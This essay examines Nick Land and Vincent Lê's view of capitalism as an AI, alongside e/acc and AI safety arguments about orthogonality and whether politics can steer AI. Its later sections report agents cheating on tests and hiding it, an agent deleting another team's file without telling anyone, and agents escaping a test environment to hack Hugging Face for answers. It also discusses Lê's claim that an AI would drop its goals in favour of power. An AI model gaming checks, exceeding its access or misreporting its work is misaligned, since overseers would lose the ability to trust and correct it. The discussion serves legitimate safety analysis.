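"Friendly AI" is an older name for an AI built so that its goals stay good for people. Lê told Land that if capitalism is an AI, then politics "is the friendly AI project". He includes the main political movements of the last century in that project. Social democracy and fascism try to regulate capitalism and subordinate it to other purposes, while communism tries to abolish it. Land agreed that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing".

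The analogy explains why some arguments about AI sound like old arguments about markets. In both, one side fears a process that nobody controls, and the other fears whoever would control it. But the analogy also groups very different aims together. Fascists wanted an economy that served one nation at the expense of others, which is not what AI researchers mean by "friendly". Those researchers also hope to give a machine good goals from the beginning, whereas firms that a government taxes or regulates from outside still pursue profit.

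Lê wondered whether there was a fourth project, based on what Curtis Yarvin, the blogger who inspired neo-reaction, calls sovereign property. Ordinary property exists only because a government permits it, whereas sovereign property can defend itself, as it would if a state were a company with tradeable shares. Land said this would not restrain capitalism, because social democracy, fascism and communism all use a political power that stands above ordinary owners, while Yarvin wanted to bring that power into the market. Land thinks a theory of capitalism has to explain how capital protects itself from politics, and he faults the Austrian economists for assuming the problem away.

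### Speed, track and the example of China

Land agreed with much of Lê's theory, but his main objection was that societies can hold capitalism back, and often have. Deleuze and Guattari adopted the anthropologist Pierre Clastres's idea that capitalism is a possibility in every society, and that societies organise themselves to keep it out. Land therefore calls capitalism an "anomalous breakout phenomenon".

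Land's chief example is China. The Chinese, he said, were "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening", and only gave way after a century of foreign invasion and defeat. The communists then shut capitalism down, Deng Xiaoping's reforms allowed it again, and Land suspects the present government would like to be able to suppress it once more. He expects it would succeed if the West collapsed and China no longer had serious rivals.

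He explains Europe's different history by its divisions. The city states of northern Italy could not agree on a common policy, so an engineer with a useful invention could take it from one to the next, and a city that refused it risked losing to a neighbour that accepted it. Land says that capitalism exploits coordination problems. He admitted, mentioning the arrival of language models, that he and other neo-reactionaries had been too gloomy about politics destroying capitalism. But he still thinks anyone who is sure that capitalism must win because it makes the most sense is "in some sense deluded".

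Lê answered, tentatively, that politics controls the speed of the process but not its direction. On this view, Chinese-style containment is the most extreme form of slowing down, though Lê said, "I still trust the plan."

Lê and Land both compared this to John Calvin's teaching that God had decided in advance who would be saved. Lê had been reading Calvin and Augustine when he began writing about Land around 2016, when left-wing accelerationists were asking what Land's theory left for people to do. He said he vaguely remembered that Calvin lets people choose how they feel about their fate, and he gave political will a similarly small role. Land replied that Calvinists never reconciled providence with human agency but did not give up on agency.

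The comparison makes politics look weaker than Lê's own theory implies, because a change of speed can decide whether several generations live out their lives, while feelings about a fixed fate change nothing. Lê's answer to Land is also very hard to test. If a government contained capitalism for a thousand years, he could describe it as slow travel along the same track, and people living then could not tell which it was.

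Land observed that Lenin and Deng both let markets back in because the alternative was hunger at home and defeat by other countries. The threat of defeat exists only while there are rivals. Land's history therefore suggests a claim that could be tested against evidence, that capitalism escapes containment when states compete but might not if they could agree to contain it together. If so, capitalism's course depends on particular political conditions, and it remains open whether people could change them.

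jamie247, in *The AI Trilemma*, a reader's account of the first part of the conversation, reports that Land sees a similar confusion in public debate about AI. People say that advanced AI makes extinction inevitable, and also that human action can still prevent it. A commenter replied that this misstates the worry. Most people who hold it think extinction would follow if somebody built such an AI before learning to make it safe, and that people can still act before then. The reply works against Lê's track as well, unless he can show that no amount of extra time would help.

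### What follows for e/acc and for AI safety

Lê did not discuss e/acc in this part of the conversation, so how his account applies to the movement has to be inferred. If he is right about means-ends reversal, techno-capital benefits people only as a by-product, and only while serving them helps firms to win. Andreessen's evidence about who gains from new technology would then be a poor guide to an automated economy. Lê could also answer Andreessen's remark that AI has no more will than a toaster by arguing that competition could favour versions of a machine that spend less on people, even if the machine had no desires. The founders of e/acc are in a more awkward position than Andreessen, because they already accept that capitalism is a form of intelligence and would have to explain why its goals should match ours. Verdon might see little need to explain this, because he is at peace with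 unmodified humans dying out.

The same reasoning counts against safety researchers who hope to give an AGI lasting human goals. Lê comes close to saying so. According to the ADM+S Centre's summary of his thesis, the leading theories may be "overestimating humanity's capacity to steer AGI's behavior". A researcher who accepted the whole account would expect a delay to postpone the loss of control without preventing it. But both conclusions depend on the step from useful means to final goal, the least secure part of the theory. Without that step, Lê has shown only that competition can push human purposes aside, which e/acc supporters and safety researchers could each treat as a problem to solve.

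Lê tends to avoid saying what anyone should do. He told Land that people at universities often ask him, "but are you for this?", and that he dismisses the question as "not really the point" for a critical philosopher in Kant's tradition. Land agreed. Yet in an undated statement on *Vincent Lê*, his profile page at the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, Lê calls AI existential safety "a crucial field" in which more research could do a great deal for human prosperity. The statement probably predates the conversation, since it describes his doctoral topic as current research. The two positions are compatible, because a person can think a danger worth studying and still keep approval and disapproval out of the analysis. But Lê also says that political will sets the speed, and anyone who has a say in that needs some view about how fast to go.

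## Where e/acc, Lê and AI safety researchers disagree

Lê, e/acc supporters and AI safety researchers disagree about how fast technology should develop because they have different expectations of what markets and AI will do to people. Evidence can bear on some of these expectations, but the economists and software testers who produced it were not testing Lê's theory, so their results apply only loosely to his claims.

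### Whether techno-capital serves people

The historical record favours e/acc. Global life expectancy was about 32 years in 1900 and is now over 70. Andreessen credits markets and technology for the increase. Governments deserve some of the credit because they built sewers and ran vaccination campaigns, but economic growth funded much of that work.

Lê can accept all of this, since he treats such gains as a by-product. Many AI safety researchers agree with Andreessen about earlier technology but think advanced AI could be different, because people might lose control of it.

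All of Andreessen's evidence, however, comes from a period when production needed people. Firms paid workers because nothing else could do the work, and governments had reason to keep taxpayers and soldiers healthy. Horses were also kept for their work. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s, but engines replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Andreessen could answer that people, unlike horses, can vote and own companies, whose profits they could live on even if nobody had a job. That is a good answer for shareholders, and taxes could spread the profits to everybody else, but both ownership and taxation depend on laws that someone has to keep in force.

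Workers' share of American income has fallen recently. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers' pay and benefits make up less than half of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. A single quarter is very weak evidence, because profits swing and statisticians revise their estimates. The decline also began long before chatbots. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, uses a different official measure, which fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Researchers disagree about the cause. Hyatt (2026), in *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice*, lists weaker unions and the rise of China alongside technological change.

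A smaller share does not have to mean lower pay. On Crosby's figures, output has to grow by a factor of

63.9 / 52.8 ≈ 1.21

for workers as a group to earn as much as before. The US economy has grown by much more than 21% since 2000, even per person, so average pay could rise while labour's share fell. The figures are therefore compatible with Andreessen's claim that people keep getting richer.

Labour's share doesn't test Lê's theory well, because people also receive profits and may spend them on consumption. His theory implies that competition pushes societies to spend less of their output on anyone's consumption and more on better means of production. In the United States, however, household consumption rose from about 60% of GDP in the 1960s to about 68% in the early 2020s. In China it is only around 40%, largely because the state has long steered savings into investment. China, which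 Land considers best at containing capitalism, therefore reinvests far more than the United States, which has freer markets. This suggests that policy strongly affects how much a society reinvests.

Only evidence from an economy in which machines do most of the work could settle the matter. If ordinary people's consumption kept rising there for decades, that would be evidence against Lê's prediction, while a fall in their consumption as output soared would be evidence against Andreessen's. Safety researchers would warn against creating such an economy without preparation, since people who had lost their economic value might no longer be able to change the outcome.

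### Whether capable systems come to want power for its own sake

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where moving along one of two perpendicular axes doesn't change the position on the other. For example, a superintelligence could in principle care only about making paperclips. Bostrom says "more or less" because there may be exceptions, such as a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal.

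The philosopher Vincent Müller describes the orthogonality thesis as one of two premises in the standard argument that AI could end humanity. The other is that AI may become intelligent enough for people to lose control of it. If the orthogonality thesis were false, one could hope that a machine clever enough to overpower us would also be too wise to harm us.

Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises one defender of the thesis for refuting only a very strong opposing view, that every superintelligence designed by humans would have one of a few goals. Even if that view is false, most of these superintelligences might still end up with similar goals. Land and Lê could therefore admit that a paperclip maximiser is possible and argue that it would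 be rare, or would soon lose to something else.

Land argues that an intelligence that improves itself will outcompete one that does not, so the only goal that lasts is more intelligence. Lumpenspace, an accelerationist who cares more about evolution than about Verdon's thermodynamics, defended a similar view in Shapira's *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. He said that among an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person, the person is by far the most interested in becoming more capable. He also said that a superintelligence would not fill the universe with paperclips, because that would be boring.

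The line of animals is weak evidence because evolution made all of them, under pressure to survive and reproduce, and engineers make AI in other ways. The argument from competition is better, but it doesn't distinguish Land's machine from Bostrom's. Instrumental convergence implies that an AI that wanted paperclips would also improve its own intelligence. If it were patient, it could reinvest everything for a thousand years before making its first paperclip, and during that time it would compete just as well as a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake.

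Lê makes his most direct case against Bostrom in *What AI Wants*, an essay he wrote as a doctoral student. He divides Bostrom's instrumental drives into two groups. Some preserve what an AI already is, including the goal its makers gave it, and others make it more creative and powerful. Lê thinks the second group is more basic. He draws on Sabina Spielrein, an early psychoanalyst who argued in 1912 that creating something new destroys what came before, as when two reproductive cells merge and cease to exist separately. Lê argues that an advanced AI would likewise give up its assigned goal, and even itself, for greater power, which it "would surely recognize" as the only end worthy of it.

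The word "worthy" is a problem for Lê's argument because an AI has to judge its goals by some standard. If it judges by the goal it already has, it will value power only as a means to that goal. It would find power worthier than paperclips only if it already valued power more, which is what Lê needs to prove. Spielrein's cells do not support the argument much, because they give themselves up without thinking.

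Reza Negarestani, whose own theory of AI Lê's doctoral thesis criticized, makes a related objection to Land in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). Land calls his imagined superintelligence Pythia and argues that if everything we want leads through Pythia, then Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani replies that needing oxygen to write doesn't mean he really wants oxygen instead of writing. Land also appeals to the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who observed that roundabout methods can produce more, as when a fisherman stops fishing for a week to make a net. Negarestani answers that a detour remains a means however long it gets, so the fisherman making a net still wants fish.

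This is right about what follows logically, but goals could still change in practice. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects both the claim that goals are independent of intelligence and the claim that intelligence determines them. One reason for this middle position is that learning can change the terms in which an agent understands its goal. Somebody who lives to please the gods and then stops believing in them has to decide what, if anything, the old goal now requires. A superintelligence might face many such decisions, and safety researchers can't assume that it would make them as we would like. But nothing here shows that it would make them in favour of power.

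People could be in danger whether Bostrom or Lê is right about orthogonality. Shapira, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at about 50%, compared people to mice whose territory humans have moved into. The mice can't guess what the humans want, but they can expect to lose land. This argument assumes only that an AI would find land useful. Orthogonality does affect the remedy. If Bostrom is right, people who manage to give an AI good goals can expect it to protect them, but if Lê is right, the AI will eventually drop those goals.

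The evidence from current systems concerns how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan, which runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published results for 20 models. The test used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

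Such a wide range, even within one company, suggests that training choices matter a great deal. The results don't suggest that more capable models misbehave more, since some of the most capable ones cheated least. But those models may have had less need to cheat, or may have detected that they were being tested. Other tests have had worse results. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit to cheating when asked.

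Cheating has something in common with means-ends reversal, though it is not the same as seeking power. Developers use a score to track whether a model has done its job, and the model learns to pursue the score instead. Negarestani's essay helps explain how this happens. He distinguishes traits that selection favours from traits that merely accompany them. Hearts, for example, evolved to pump blood, and the thumping noise is a by-product. Training that rewards high scores can therefore produce a model that cheats, even though nobody wanted one. This is also a problem for Verdon's comparison of customers with dog breeders, because customers who choose the most useful model may get traits they did not choose.

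InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports a more alarming case from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access as a means to a better score, which fits Bostrom's account more closely than Lê's. The article also mentions Anthropic research which found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Goals can evidently shift in ways that developers did not intend, but that is not the same as a shift towards seeking power for its own sake.

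A better test would make an agent choose between its assigned goal and gaining power. Researchers could give an agent a task it can finish, but let it gain more computing power only by leaving the task undone. Bostrom's theory predicts that an agent with a stable goal would finish the task. Lê's predicts that agents would increasingly choose the computing power as they became more intelligent, whatever task their developers had trained them to do. If that happened across many systems with different kinds of training, it would be strong evidence for Lê's theory.

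### Whether politics can change the direction of AI

Lê told Land that politics can change capitalism's speed but not its direction. Verdon thinks nobody can stop progress, but he treats who will hold the most capable AI as an open question. Most AI safety researchers want to change the direction, and those who favour a slowdown usually want it so that there is time to do so.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. In December the forecasters of the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime,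 and a pause at one company does not bind its rivals.

The estimate doesn't clearly support Lê, because he says that politics does control the speed, and here a leading company barely changed it. The delay was also one firm's decision rather than an act of politics, so it shows little about what a government, or several governments acting together, could do.

Amodei also proposed laws, some of which would affect more than the speed of AI development. One would slow development by having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Others would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. A test that only adds a month of paperwork would also just slow development. But if a model fails and its developer has to retrain it until it stops cheating, the public gets a different model from the one it would otherwise have had.

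One precedent for this kind of rule is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers switched to other chemicals and went on selling refrigerators, so the agreement changed what the industry made without slowing it much. AI is a harder case. Chemists could measure the harmful substances and had substitutes for them, but nobody can reliably measure an AI's goals, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere.

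Lê's best reply would be that competition weakens such rules over time. A company or country that puts itself at a disadvantage for the sake of safety should lose to one that doesn't. Gray Swan's results do not show this happening, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. However, customers have their own reasons to prefer an agent that does its job, so a fairer test of Lê's view would be a safety measure that makes a product slower or more expensive without benefiting the buyer.

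Negarestani argues against the idea that competition has a fixed direction. He draws on Aleksandr Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who developed a general theory of organisation. For Bogdanov, selection always takes place in some environment, and people can change that environment. A market that admits only AI models that have passed an outside test may select different winners from one where any AI can be sold. Negarestani concedes that thinking sometimes cannot master events. He says that thinking is not a steering wheel but can design "the steering gear", meaning procedures for challenging decisions and correcting mistakes.

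Negarestani also argues that Land treats winning as proof that the winner deserved to win. He finds the same reasoning in a 2019 paper in which Lê defended Land against him, and in which "only time will tell" replaces argument as the test of an idea. Negarestani answers that anyone who says time will decide is still offering a reason. His criticism works against anyone who thinks a victorious machine would have proved its values correct. It is much weaker against the prediction that machines will replace us, since they could do so without having any right to.

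Noys (2025) argues in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that accelerationists turn technology "from a social reality into a mythic force" and so lose sight of who controls it. He includes e/acc, which he says presents a science-fiction nightmare, corporations as living beings, as a promise. The criticism applies to Land, and to Lê when he describes capitalism as a superintelligence with drives of its own. It applies less to Verdon, who counts control of AI among his main worries. Amodei's delay partly supports Noys, since an identifiable person announced it and gave reasons. But the forecast of 2 to 3 days suggests that controlling one company is not enough to control the whole process.

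Lê's claim about speed and direction would be easier to test if researchers compared AI systems at the same level of capability rather than on the same date. Suppose one group of countries required outside testing, another did not, and the first group fell two years behind. If the first group's models behaved the same as the second group's had at the same level of capability, the rules would have changed only the speed of development. If they cheated less or accepted correction more readily, the rules would also have changed its direction.
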